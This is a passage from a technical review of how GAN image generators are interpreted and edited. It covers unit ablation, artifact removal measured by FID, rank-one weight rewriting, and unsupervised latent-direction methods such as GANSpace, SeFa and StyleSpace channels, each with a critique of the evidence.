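Door insertion also complicates the idea of a "door unit", because the same 20 units produce a door in one place and nothing in another. Their effect therefore depends partly on the rest of the layer. An average over all positions combines a few large effects with many that are close to zero. The search also can't detect this problem, because its sample excludes empty positions where even the full set of units would fail to produce a door.

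### Removing units from a classifier

The 2020 paper also applied ablation to a classifier, and the results help explain the earlier finding about selective units. The classifier, VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, and its last convolutional layer has 512 units. Bau and colleagues removed each unit in turn and recorded how much worse the network became at telling one type of scene from all the others.

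For ski resorts, the four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, when random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only the top 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%. The pattern held on average across all the scene types.

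Units can therefore be vital for one class and still look unimportant in a test of overall accuracy, because each class is a small part of the total. The researchers also selected units more carefully than in the GAN experiments. They ranked the units by their effect on training images and measured the result on held-out images, so the drop for ski resorts doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter in the test sample.

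They also found that, in this classifier, the units important to the most classes tended to have the highest IoU with some concept. They did not use these concept labels to choose the 20 units, whereas in the same paper's GAN experiments they chose units by label alone.

### Units that cause artifacts

Some generated pictures contain smears, blotches or other obvious flaws, called artifacts. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for units responsible for them. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they viewed the ten images out of 1,000 that activated it most, and flagged the unit if those images had noticeable artifacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes, then set all 20 to zero.

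They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes two sets of images, here real and generated, through an image classifier called Inception and records a long list of internal activations for each image. The FID compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

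The subscript r stands for real and g for generated. With a single activation per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 5 and 3, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. A lower FID is better, but because it compares whole sets of images, it can't be used to tell whether a particular image is flawed.

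| Units set to zero | FID | Judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 "artifact" units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The human scores come from 20,000 judgements by online workers, on 1,000 images per method. *On the Units of GANs* gives different numbers for what it describes as the same test. There, the FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and the preference scores were 79.0% and 50.8% respectively. In both versions, the FID improved by a little under 40%.

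The random control rules out the possibility that zeroing any 20 units improves the images. But Bau and colleagues chose the 10,000 generated images in the FID test for high activation of the same 20 units. The starting FID of 43.16 therefore doesn't describe the GAN's typical output, and the gain on a random sample would probably be smaller.

Choosing the images this way also weakens the control. The artifact units are unusually active in these images, while 20 random units may not be, so zeroing the artifact units changes the activations more. A fairer comparison would be to zero 20 other units without flagged flaws, in images where those units are unusually active, and see whether that helps too. The 72.4% preference still suggests that people saw a real improvement in the chosen images.

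Bau and colleagues also tried to replace the manual step with the unit-by-unit FID score they had used to filter unrealistic units. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 flagged by hand, so precision and recall were both 50%. Two random sets of 20 from 512 units would share fewer than one on average, so the score clearly measures something relevant.

### Later tests of the artifact units

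Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested the automatic score on images chosen independently of the units. They sorted generated images by hand into normal and flawed, and collected 1,000 flawed ones from each of three Progressive GANs.

They compared the score with their own selection rule. The rule takes a classifier trained to recognize flawed images and outlines the flaws with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision. It then picks the units whose feature maps overlap most with the outlines. This is the IoU labelling method with "flaw" as the concept. The table shows the FID after zeroing each kind of unit.

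| Flawed images of | Unchanged | Random units | Units with the worst FID | Units matching outlined flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 46.95 | 53.43 | 40.66 | 32.82 |
| Faces | 36.16 | 42.10 | 44.37 | 35.40 |
| Bedrooms | 61.17 | 67.46 | 48.48 | 44.93 |

Choosing units by the automatic score improved the images of churches and bedrooms, but it made faces worse, slightly more so than choosing units at random. With only 1,000 images, that difference of about two points may not mean much, but the eight-point difference between using the score and changing no units is more likely to be real.

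Ablating random units also did harm in all three models here, whereas it made no difference in *GAN Dissection*. One likely reason is the number of units ablated, which Tousi and colleagues give as 20% of a layer, or about 100 out of 512. They found that ablating more units removes more of a flaw but also degrades the rest of the picture. In one church image, a stain in the corner shrank while the trees and the church got worse.

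Looking at individual units showed why the automatic choices go wrong. The unit with the fifth-worst FID in one layer of a church GAN mostly activates on pictures that look natural. Several units were involved in one kind of flawed texture, and neither automatic rule included all of them in its top 20, so the flaw remained until the researchers picked 15 units by hand.

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, chose which neurons to switch off without using labels. By "neuron" they mean one channel at one position, so a unit in a 4 by 4 layer contains 16 neurons. They used 30,000 latent vectors to estimate how often each neuron is active, then zeroed the neurons active for no more than 30% of the vectors. Doing this in three early layers of StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, lowered the FID of face images from 48.9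 to 29.6, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers raised it to 178.0. In the earliest layer alone, however, zeroing random neurons did slightly better than their method, with an FID of 43.5 against 44.9.

Choi and colleagues also found that images generated with few rarely active neurons switched on looked realistic but lacked variety, while those generated with many were more unusual and more often flawed. Zeroing rare activations seems to make an image more typical, which removes both flaws and harmless oddities. This may also explain part of the improvement in *GAN Dissection*, since setting a highly active unit to zero also removes whatever was unusual about the image.

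### From units to directions in the weights

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited the generator's weights along a direction rather than choosing units. Because this changes the layer itself, every later image follows the new rule, without the override that ablation applies to the layer's output each time the network runs.

They treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key, k, is the list of activations that the layer receives at one position (unrelated to the insertion constant above). A value, v, is the pattern that the layer outputs around that position. For a 3 by 3 convolution with 512 input channels and 256 output channels, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304. The layer's weights, W, map keys to values, with v ≈ Wk.

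Suppose a user wants the key for the top of a tower, k\*, to produce a treetop, v\*. The weights should change so that k\* gives v\*, while all other keys keep their old values as nearly as possible. For a purely linear layer, this problem has an exact solution:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^{\mathsf T}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*$$

W₀ holds the old weights and W₁ the new ones. C records how strongly the incoming channels are active, alone and together, over many images. The vector Λ sets how much each output changes. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the dot product of d and k, so the output doesn't change for a key at right angles to d. The weight change is *rank-one* because its effect depends on only one direction in the incoming activations.

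The matrix C keeps the edit away from directions that other keys use heavily. If two uncorrelated channels have squared activations that average 4 and 1, and k\* is (1, 1), then d is (0.25, 1). The edit depends mainly on the second channel because the first is often strongly active for other keys. Real layers aren't linear, so the researchers keep the direction d from this formula and find Λ by optimization.

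The comparison most relevant to units involves watermarks. A StyleGAN2 church model sometimes produces images with text across them, like the watermarks on stock photographs. Bau and colleagues outlined the text in ten images and used these examples to rank units and to find a direction. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

| Change to the model | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
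|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the rest of the picture, while the rank-one change left it mostly intact. This is good evidence that the watermark depends on a mixture of units that ablation can only approximate, by removing many whole units and everything else they do. It isn't a pure contest between units and directions, though. The rank-one method also optimized its change towards an example without a watermark, which plain ablation doesn't do. (The example came from an image that the 30-unit ablation had cleaned successfully.)

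Restricting the edit to a chosen direction made it more precise. When the researchers replaced domes with spires, the restricted edit correctly changed 92.0% of the dome pixels, compared with 80.7% when they optimized all the weights of the same layer without this restriction and 41.2% when they retrained the whole generator on the examples. The restricted edit also changed the rest of the image far less than either alternative. Replacing domes with trees was harder, and the restricted edit correctly changed 48.7% of the dome pixels.

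*A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing and Restoration* (2022) presents rewriting as a follow-up to the failed door insertions, which suggested that the generator applies learned rules about what can go where. Bau and colleagues tested one such rule in a kitchen generator, where adding a window also adds reflections to shiny tabletops, but they did not try to put a door in the sky. They made 15 pairs of kitchens by switching window units on and off, and looked for a rank-one change to a single layer that would swap the bright reflections for dim ones. After the change, adding a window made the reflections weaker.

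The direction still depends on examples that a person selects. In the editing tool, the user copies an object, pastes it into one image, then marks a few similar places where the new rule should apply. When the direction came from a single image, the share of dome pixels that turned into trees fell from 48.7% to 39.7%.

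## Finding GAN controls without labels, 2020–2021

The object labels in *GAN Dissection* came from a segmentation model, and the directions for rewriting a generator came from examples that a person had marked. Early searches for directions in the latent space also relied on labels. InterFaceGAN, a supervised method for editing faces, uses a classifier to sort generated faces by an attribute such as smiling, then fits a flat boundary between the two groups of latent vectors. Moving a vector straight across the boundary adds or removes the smile. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, put the requirement at about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples for each attribute.

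Labels also restrict the search to attributes that somebody has thought of. In 2020, several groups tried computing candidate directions from the generator and then having a person work out what each one does. Härkönen and colleagues describe their method, GANSpace, as a way to browse the concepts a GAN has learned, rather than look for a specific one such as a smile.

### Principal components of w

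GANSpace uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA would find nothing useful in z, which has the same spread in every direction. StyleGAN's second vector, w, is more promising, because the network that computes w from z can learn to stretch some directions and squeeze others.

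Härkönen and colleagues drew a million random vectors z, computed w for each, and ran PCA on the results, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. With all 512 principal components as the columns of a matrix V, an edit is:

$$w' = w + Vx$$

The vector x has one entry per component. It works like a panel of 512 sliders, all at zero until the user moves one.

This calculation uses no images. PCA ranks directions by how much w varies along them, but the later layers could in principle be insensitive to a direction with a large spread, or very sensitive to one with a small spread. The researchers therefore had to check afterwards whether the ranking meant anything visually.

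### From BigGAN's activations back to z

BigGAN has no intermediate latent vector w, so GANSpace runs PCA on the activations of an early layer and then finds which changes to z correspond to each component. It generates random vectors z_j, records the layer's activations y_j, and computes their principal components V and mean μ. Each sample's coordinates, x_j = Vᵀ(y_j − μ), contain one number per component.

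Next comes a regression. For component k, they look for the latent direction u_k that best reproduces each z_j when multiplied by that sample's coordinate:

$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \left\lVert u\,x_j^k - z_j \right\rVert^2$$

For a single component, the solution is a weighted sum of the latent vectors:

$$u_k = \frac{\sum_j x_j^k z_j}{\sum_j (x_j^k)^2}$$

With just two samples, z = (1, 0) with coordinate 2 and z = (0, 1) with coordinate 1, the top of the fraction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1) and the bottom is 2² + 1² = 5, so u = (0.4, 0.2). The direction leans towards the first axis because the sample on that axis had the higher coordinate. It fits neither sample well (for the first, twice u is (0.8, 0.4) rather than (1, 0)), but it only has to capture how z changes on average as the coordinate increases. The real regression uses a fresh set of random vectors and solves for all the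 components together.

For BigGAN, the researchers used the first linear layer because it gave more useful controls than later layers. For StyleGAN, they preferred PCA on w to PCA on feature maps for the same reason. The method therefore depended on their judgement of which controls were useful even before PCA ranked the directions.

### Restricting an edit to some layers

Many components change several things at once. Component 1 of a StyleGAN2 face model (the numbering starts at 0) turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. But StyleGAN feeds w into every layer separately, so a user can add the component to only some layers' copies of w. Adding component 1 to only the first three layers turns the head with little other change. Component 4 changes lighting, age and hairstyle together, but mostly just lighting when restricted to layers 5 to 17. Component 10 changes hair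 colour when applied only to layers 7 and 8.

BigGAN also feeds z into its later layers, and Härkönen and colleagues found that they could vary these inputs one layer at a time, although the model had not been trained for this. Doing so gave them controls for foliage lushness, time of day and cloud cover. They judged these inputs to be more entangled than StyleGAN's.

Restricting an edit to certain layers makes the controls much cleaner but also multiplies the number of candidates. A model with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, from a single layer to all 18. With 512 components, that makes 87,552 possible edits, not counting different edit strengths.

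### What the components control

In all the models the researchers explored, only about the first 20 components made large changes to geometry and viewpoint. Later components preserved the layout and changed the object's appearance, the background and details. In the face model, only the first three components rotated the face, and no component moved it sideways, because the training photographs were carefully aligned.

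The first 100 components of the face model account for 85% of the variance in w, the first 200 for 92.5% and the first 400 for 98.5%. When the researchers generated faces with the later components removed, they found that the first 100 determined nearly all of a face's overall appearance, while the other 412 made subtle but visible adjustments to shape and tone. A user exploring the main variations therefore has 100 sliders to try instead of 512, but each can be applied to 171 layer ranges, which still leaves 17,100 combinations.

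BigGAN's components seem to be largely the same across image classes. Component 6, for example, zoomed in or out for every class the researchers tested. But later components can have different meanings in different classes. One direction makes the picture bluer, which suggests winter in some classes and only night-time in others.

### Eight components against eight random directions

Härkönen and colleagues compared the first eight principal components with eight random directions to show that principal components are special. They started from one StyleGAN2 image of a cat and randomized some of its 512 coordinates while keeping the rest fixed.

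| Directions | 8 fixed, 504 randomized | 8 randomized, 504 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 principal components | Pose and camera angle stay, appearance changes | Appearance stays, pose changes |
| 8 random directions | Almost everything changes | Almost nothing changes |

The evidence is sample images, with no score. The bottom row is also what one would expect whatever the directions mean. Eight random directions out of 512 hold on average 1.6% of the variance, so randomizing them can't do much. The first eight principal components hold far more, by construction. A large effect from them confirms that variance in w shows up in the image, which is useful to know but expected.

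In the top row, the first eight components control pose and leave appearance alone, which their large variance doesn't explain. In datasets of aligned pictures, such as faces, the first few components often change identity and style as well as geometry.

The test also treats the eight components as a block. Rotating them among themselves, as Bau and colleagues rotated the units of AlexNet, would leave the top row looking the same, because the block would still cover the same eight dimensions. The test is therefore evidence that a small set of dimensions governs pose, but it provides little evidence about whether component 3, for example, is any more meaningful than a mixture of components 3 and 5. For four models, the researchers also displayed 20 single random directions next to the first 20 components, and reported that every random direction mixed pose with appearance. That comparison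 concerns single directions, but readers again have to judge it by eye.

### Controls with side effects

Some entanglement remained even when edits were restricted to certain layers. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car moved it to woods or city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Moving one gender control toward male tended to put the person in front of a microphone. Härkönen and colleagues attribute such effects to the training photographs, where sports cars probably appear on open roads more often. If so, the car and the road vary together in the generator, and choosing a different component may not separate them.

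Other edits worked only on some images, and their names describe what they do to those images. A control for wrinkles aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's. Make-up and lipstick controls had little or no effect on male faces. By combining a "masculine" edit with an "adult" edit, the researchers could produce every combination except a masculine young boy. Similarly, the door units added doors to buildings but never to the sky.

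### How a component gets its name

GANSpace uses PCA to order components automatically by variance. A person then moves sliders, tries different ranges of layers, decides which edits make sense and names them. The researchers built an interface for this and call the naming an optional, one-time effort, but without it the components have only numbers.

The names depend heavily on these manual choices. Component 0 changes gender when applied to all layers, but is called "makeup" when applied to layer 8 alone. "White hair" is component 57, well down the ranking, applied to layers 7 to 9. The person also chooses how far to move along a component. Most of the first ten or so components make the image unrealistic beyond two standard deviations, whereas "face roundness", component 37 in the first five layers, works up to 20. A random face would practically never be that far from the average, so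 this control takes the generator far outside its normal range.

The comparison with supervised methods has the same limitation. Härkönen and colleagues show edits from earlier supervised methods beside edits from GANSpace, and several pairs look very close. They found the GANSpace edits by hand in the interface, using the supervised edits as targets. The matches show that GANSpace's candidates include edits similar to the supervised ones, which is impressive for a method that used no labels. They don't show whether a user who didn't already know what to look for would have found those edits, or how many supervised edits have no match. The researchers also noticed slightly more entanglement in the GANSpace edits.

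### Independent components

PCA produces components that are uncorrelated and at right angles, but there is no strong reason for meaningful attributes to be at right angles. Independent component analysis (ICA) drops that requirement and looks for components that are statistically independent, meaning the value of one gives no information about the others. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace and concluded that ICA can give more varied and less entangled edits.

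They judged entanglement by looking at examples. For a quantitative test, they applied a random edit to each of 1,000 generated faces and computed the FID between the edited and original images. On StyleGAN2, with edits of moderate strength, the FID was 25.3 for PCA, no better for ICA with 20 components (25.5), and clearly better for ICA with 100 (20.1). But PCA had 500 components, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the number of components. On a second, smaller GAN, ICA made almost no difference to the FID.

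FID is also an odd measure for this purpose, because edits that barely changed anything would score very well. The claim about variety is open to doubt too. Palaev and colleagues list brightness and background among the directions that ICA found and the original method did not, but Härkönen and colleagues had reported a control for lightness and background, which they made by restricting component 8 to one layer.

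ICA may offer little improvement over PCA in StyleGAN2, because the principal coordinates are already nearly independent. Härkönen and colleagues found at most 0.3 bits of mutual information between pairs of them, while each coordinate carries 7 to 9 bits by itself. Many of the edits are still entangled, so statistical independence in w evidently doesn't guarantee that each coordinate changes only one thing in the picture.

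### SeFa: directions from the weights alone

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without samples as well as labels. Their method, SeFa, looks only at the weights of the first step that acts on the latent vector. In most GANs this step is y = Az + b, with a weight matrix A and a bias b. Moving z by an amount α along a direction n changes the output to:

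$$y' = A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

The change, αAn, is the same for every image. If An is zero, the edit does nothing, so Shen and Zhou look for directions of length 1 that make An as long as possible. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, the directions that AᵀA stretches most without turning.

For example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvectors lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Moving one unit along (1, 1) changes y by a length of 3, while moving one unit along (1, −1) changes it by 1. Moving one unit along either axis changes y by about 2.2. SeFa therefore ranks (1, 1) first.

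For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into a layer's scales and offsets. In SeFa, the user also chooses which layers to use and can stack the matrices of several. The calculation takes less than a second.

SeFa and GANSpace should give almost the same directions in the same order on the BigGAN layer that Härkönen and colleagues used for GANSpace. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as PCA on the weights and GANSpace as PCA on the latent vectors. The BigGAN layer is linear, and z has equal spread in every direction, so the activations vary most along the directions that the layer's weight matrix A stretches most. GANSpace's regression then recovers the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the directions SeFa uses.

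Shen and Zhou report how many directions on a fixed list make sense, which the GANSpace study does not. Ten annotators examined the top 50 directions from each group of layers in five models. In the bottom two layers, between 9 and 15 of the 50 were meaningful, depending on the model. Higher layers had more meaningful directions. From layer 6 upwards in the anime-face model, presumably 50 directions had an obvious effect and 38 had a meaningful one. (The paper assigns these counts the other way round, but a direction can hardly be meaningful without a visible effect.) So, at least in the bottom layers, even a highly ranked direction, which changes the generator's internal values a lot, may mean nothing to a person.

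The variance rule also misses attributes that matter to people but vary little in the model. In a Progressive GAN trained on faces, SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. Its best available direction, for gender, raised a classifier's score for gender by 0.55, for age by 0.46 and for eyeglasses by only 0.09. InterFaceGAN's direction, trained on labels, raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24. Shen and Zhou explain that wearing glasses isn't a large variation, so it doesn't satisfy the rule for choosing directions.

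In a direct comparison on StyleGAN faces, people thought SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace in 59% of cases, a modest advantage. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that the gender directions from both methods also changed age. It used directions that the two groups had published, so even directions already picked out as good can change attributes they shouldn't.

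### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained a set of directions to have effects that were easy to tell apart, instead of using variance as the criterion. Two directions with clearly different effects are less likely to be mixtures of the same attributes.

The generator stays fixed. Each training step picks a random vector z, one of K directions, and a distance ε between −6 and 6. The generator makes one image from z and another from z shifted by that distance along the chosen direction. A second network, the reconstructor, takes both images and predicts the direction and the distance. Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce the errors in both predictions. Without the penalty for distance errors, some directions collapsed and turned every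 face or digit into the same image, which made them easy for the reconstructor to recognize but useless for editing.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then rated every direction in each set. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect on different images and changed one easily understood thing. The table gives the average share of directions they judged interpretable.

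| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | ImageNet photographs (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Axes of z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Trained | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

This is stronger evidence than a gallery of good examples because it includes the failures. Training helped a lot for digits and anime faces. On the Progressive GAN, trained directions performed practically the same as random ones, although the paper also shows some attractive examples from that model. On BigGAN, trained directions were barely better than the coordinate axes of z.

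The axes of z probably scored high in the original BigGAN because each one affects only one stage of the generator, while a random direction changes all of them. This need not contradict the argument that the axes are no more special than random directions, because that argument concerns the distribution of z, and the network that receives z may treat some directions differently. The raters' descriptions also fit this explanation, since 83% of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture, and the interpretable random directions that changed geometry all zoomed the image.

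How easily a reconstructor could tell directions apart was also a poor guide to whether people found them interpretable. On BigGAN, the reconstructor identified random directions more accurately than axes (76% against 66%), yet people found the axes interpretable more than three times as often. On the Progressive GAN, training the directions raised the reconstructor's accuracy from 60% for random directions to 90%, but raised the human score by only 0.01.

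The method found controls that nobody had specified in advance, including a BigGAN direction that turned the background white and left the main object in place. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to generate training images with the main object outlined, then trained another network on them. That network found the main objects in real photographs about as well as other methods with similar supervision. A set of directions can therefore contain a very useful one even if the set as a whole is hardly more interpretable than the axes of z.

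### Single style channels

All these methods mix coordinates. Wu and colleagues returned to single channels, this time through StyleGAN's scales. They worked with StyleGAN2, which builds the normalization into the convolution. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) recount in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that this change removed artifacts resembling water drops. StyleGAN2 has one scale per channel, called a *style channel*, and together these scales form StyleSpace, or S.

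A model that generates faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 style channels. Of these, 6,048 scale feature maps, and changing one makes a unit's contribution stronger or weaker over the whole picture. Such a channel is therefore much closer to the units of *GAN Dissection* than to a principal component. The other 3,040 belong to layers that convert feature maps into colours, and changing them altered the colours of large areas without any local effect.

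Wu and colleagues first compared the coordinates of different latent spaces. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with 40 attribute classifiers, and kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. They then trained models on clear examples to predict the attributes from z, w or s (the full list of style channels), and used these models to score each space on three measures. *Disentanglement* is high when each coordinate captures at most one attribute, *completeness* is high when each attribute depends on at most one coordinate, and *informativeness* is high when the predictions are accurate.

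| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Attributes are almost equally predictable from w and from StyleSpace, as expected, since StyleGAN2 computes all the scales from w. But they line up better with individual coordinates in StyleSpace. The rotation test on AlexNet gave the same kind of result, though StyleSpace also has 18 times as many coordinates as w and so more chances of a good match. A second comparison largely removes that advantage by giving each of the 18 layers its own w, which makes 9,216 coordinates, slightly more than in StyleSpace. StyleSpace still had higher disentanglement on the same images, 0.63 against 0.54, though the gap was smaller than in the first comparison.

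### Locating the channels

To find what a channel affects, Wu and colleagues compute how sensitive each part of the image is to a small change in it. This gives a gradient map, a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A segmentation model outlines regions such as hair and mouth on the same grid. For each region, they keep the channel's most sensitive cells, as many as the region has, and score the overlap:

$$\mathrm{OC} = \frac{\text{cells shared by both masks}}{(\text{cells in the region})^2}$$

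Squaring the denominator favours small regions. If hair covers 200 cells and the channel's mask shares 190 of them, hair scores 190/40,000, or 0.00475. If the mask also shares just 2 cells with a 20-cell mouth, the mouth scores 2/400, or 0.005, and the channel is labelled "mouth". The researchers chose the square because it gave a good balance in practice, but a different exponent could change some channels' labels.

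They repeat this for 1,000 images. A channel counts as *locally active* if one region has the highest score in most of the images and no other region does so more than half as often. This consistency requirement is stricter than any in *GAN Dissection*, where a unit could qualify with a small average overlap.

In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) passed, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. These figures count channels with a consistent location. Some of those have no effect that a person could name, so 1,871 is not the number of interpretable channels. The researchers themselves judged the most localized channels in nine regions of the face. They found 37 of the top 45 (five per region) meaningful, or 82%, but only 103 of the top 180 (twenty per region), or 57%.

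### From a channel to an attribute

Hundreds of channels affect hair, so location alone isn't enough to find one that controls grey hair. Wu and colleagues collect images that have the attribute and look for channels whose values are consistently unusual in them. They express each channel's value in every example as a number of standard deviations from the overall average, then divide the size of the mean deviation by the spread among the examples. A channel that averages 1.5 standard deviations above the overall average with a spread of 0.5 scores 3, while one that averages 2 above with a spread of 2 scores 1, so the first ranks higher.

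This step uses labels, though far fewer than InterFaceGAN does. In tests on three attributes, with 20 examples and the search restricted to the right region, the top five channels included a working control more than 92% of the time.

The researchers started with 40 facial attributes and removed 14 as rare, ambiguous or too neutral. For each of the other 26, they ranked the channels using 1,000 examples and inspected the top 30 by hand. They found at least one clean single-channel control for 16 attributes, including gender, smiling, lipstick and grey hair. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel worked.

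For the other ten, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", no single channel would do. Youth has no channel of its own, but there are separate ones for wrinkles, eyeglasses and grey hair. Whether this is a failure depends on what one wants. An artist may prefer separate controls, while somebody who wants to make a face older has to combine several. (Bushy eyebrows were also on the list of failures, although the search by location had found a channel for them, so at least some of the ten reflect the selection rule.)

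### Are single channels cleaner?

Wu and colleagues compared their channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They edited the same 3,000 images with each method until a classifier's score for the target attribute had changed by the same amount. Then they averaged how far the scores for all the other attributes had moved, in standard deviations. They call this average *attribute dependency*, and lower is better.

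Matching the strength of the edits is important because a weak edit has few side effects. The average change across other attributes could still hide a serious side effect. With 30 other attributes, an edit that moved age by 0.6 standard deviations and nothing else would score only 0.02. The researchers therefore also recorded the largest change in any other attribute. Single channels scored lower than both other methods on both measures, for all three attributes and at every strength tested. Editing single channels also changed the person's identity less.

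The classifiers are biased. The lipstick classifier, for example, could miss lipstick on a man. Using changes in score instead of yes-or-no answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The choice of attributes is a bigger limitation. All three attributes are among the 16 that have a clean channel, and the comparison leaves out attributes such as youth, where a mixed direction might well do better. The comparison is good evidence that a single channel is the cleanest of the three controls for attributes that have one.

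### Choosing among 9,000 channels

Choosing among StyleSpace channels is also a problem because many do similar things. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022) note in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* that more than 300 channels control hair. They looked, without using attribute labels, for a short list of channels that together cover what the model can do.

They change each channel up and down in 128 images and record where the picture changes, then group channels with similar effects. A greedy procedure builds the list one channel at a time. It rewards channels that resemble many others and so represent them well, and it adds a bonus for variety:

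$$\sum_{k}\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\text{reward}_i\Big)$$

The reward measures how visibly a channel changes the image, and the inner sum covers the channels already chosen from that group. Suppose a hair group has two channels with rewards of 5 and 4, and a mouth group has one with a reward of 3. The procedure chooses the first hair channel first. Adding the second hair channel would raise the bonus from log 6 to log 10, a gain of 0.51, while adding the mouth channel gains log 4, or 1.39, so the procedure chooses the mouth channel next. Without the bonus for variety, the top 25 channels for faces affected only two regions.

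Simsar and colleagues then asked 25 people to rate the top ten controls from each method on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | How disentangled | How meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.46 | 3.45 |
| SeFa | 2.91 | 3.26 |
| Style channels | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Taking the top ten by a fixed rule removes most of the hand-picking, so this is a useful test of the automatic rankings. However, it puts GANSpace at a disadvantage because it uses the raw components without the layer restriction that Härkönen and colleagues relied on to clean them up. SeFa had a small advantage because the researchers tried several groups of layers and kept the best. GANSpace would probably do better if a person chose the layers, but the ratings would then partly measure that person's skill.

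### What depends on StyleGAN's design

These results support using single channels again, after PCA and SeFa had moved away from them, but they don't show that units are better than directions in general, because a direction in w and a style channel belong to different spaces. Each coordinate of w affects the scales of a whole layer, which is how Wu and colleagues explain its entanglement. With 512 numbers controlling 9,088 scales, there is usually no direction in w that changes one scale without changing the others. Part of the advantage of style channels therefore comes from finer control, and would remain even if the individual axes of StyleSpace were no better than other directions in that space.

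A fairer test would compare a single style channel with a mixture of a few style channels fitted to the same attribute. Fong and Vedaldi had made that kind of comparison for classifiers, and the mixtures did better. Wu and colleagues left such mixtures to future work, as did Simsar and colleagues, who point out that complex edits such as ageing need several channels. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that many attributes in StyleGAN2 line up better with single channels than with the coordinates of w, and that where a clean channel exists, it works better than the directions people had found in w.

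It is also uncertain how far this applies outside StyleGAN. Progressive GAN has no style channels. BigGAN sets a gain for each channel, but neither study tested whether those gains behave like style channels. PCA is easier to transfer because it needs only a set of vectors. Researchers later applied it to the h-space of diffusion models, while style channels needed more adaptation.

To edit a real photograph with StyleGAN2, a user first has to find latent values that reproduce it. Wu and colleagues got the most accurate copies by adjusting all the style channels freely and the least accurate by adjusting w, but later edits looked most natural with w and least natural with the style channels. With 9,088 channels to adjust, the search can match the photograph using a combination of channel values that the generator would never produce from any w, and changing a single channel from there often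 causes visible artifacts.

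## The diffusion bottleneck as a semantic latent space, 2022–2023

By 2022, researchers could make a GAN's faces smile by moving a latent vector or changing one style channel, but real photographs were hard to edit this way. Diffusion models could reproduce photographs almost perfectly with DDIM, but nobody knew of a latent space in a trained diffusion model where a shift would add a smile. Kwon and colleagues looked for such a space without changing the models' weights.

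Earlier ways of editing images with diffusion models all had drawbacks. When a second image is mixed in as a guide, it is unclear which of that image's attributes should carry over. Steering with a classifier requires one trained on noisy images. DiffusionCLIP (2021) retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. The simplest method, adjusting the starting noise x_T until the image fits a text description, tends to distort the image or make the wrong edit.

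### Shifting the predicted noise

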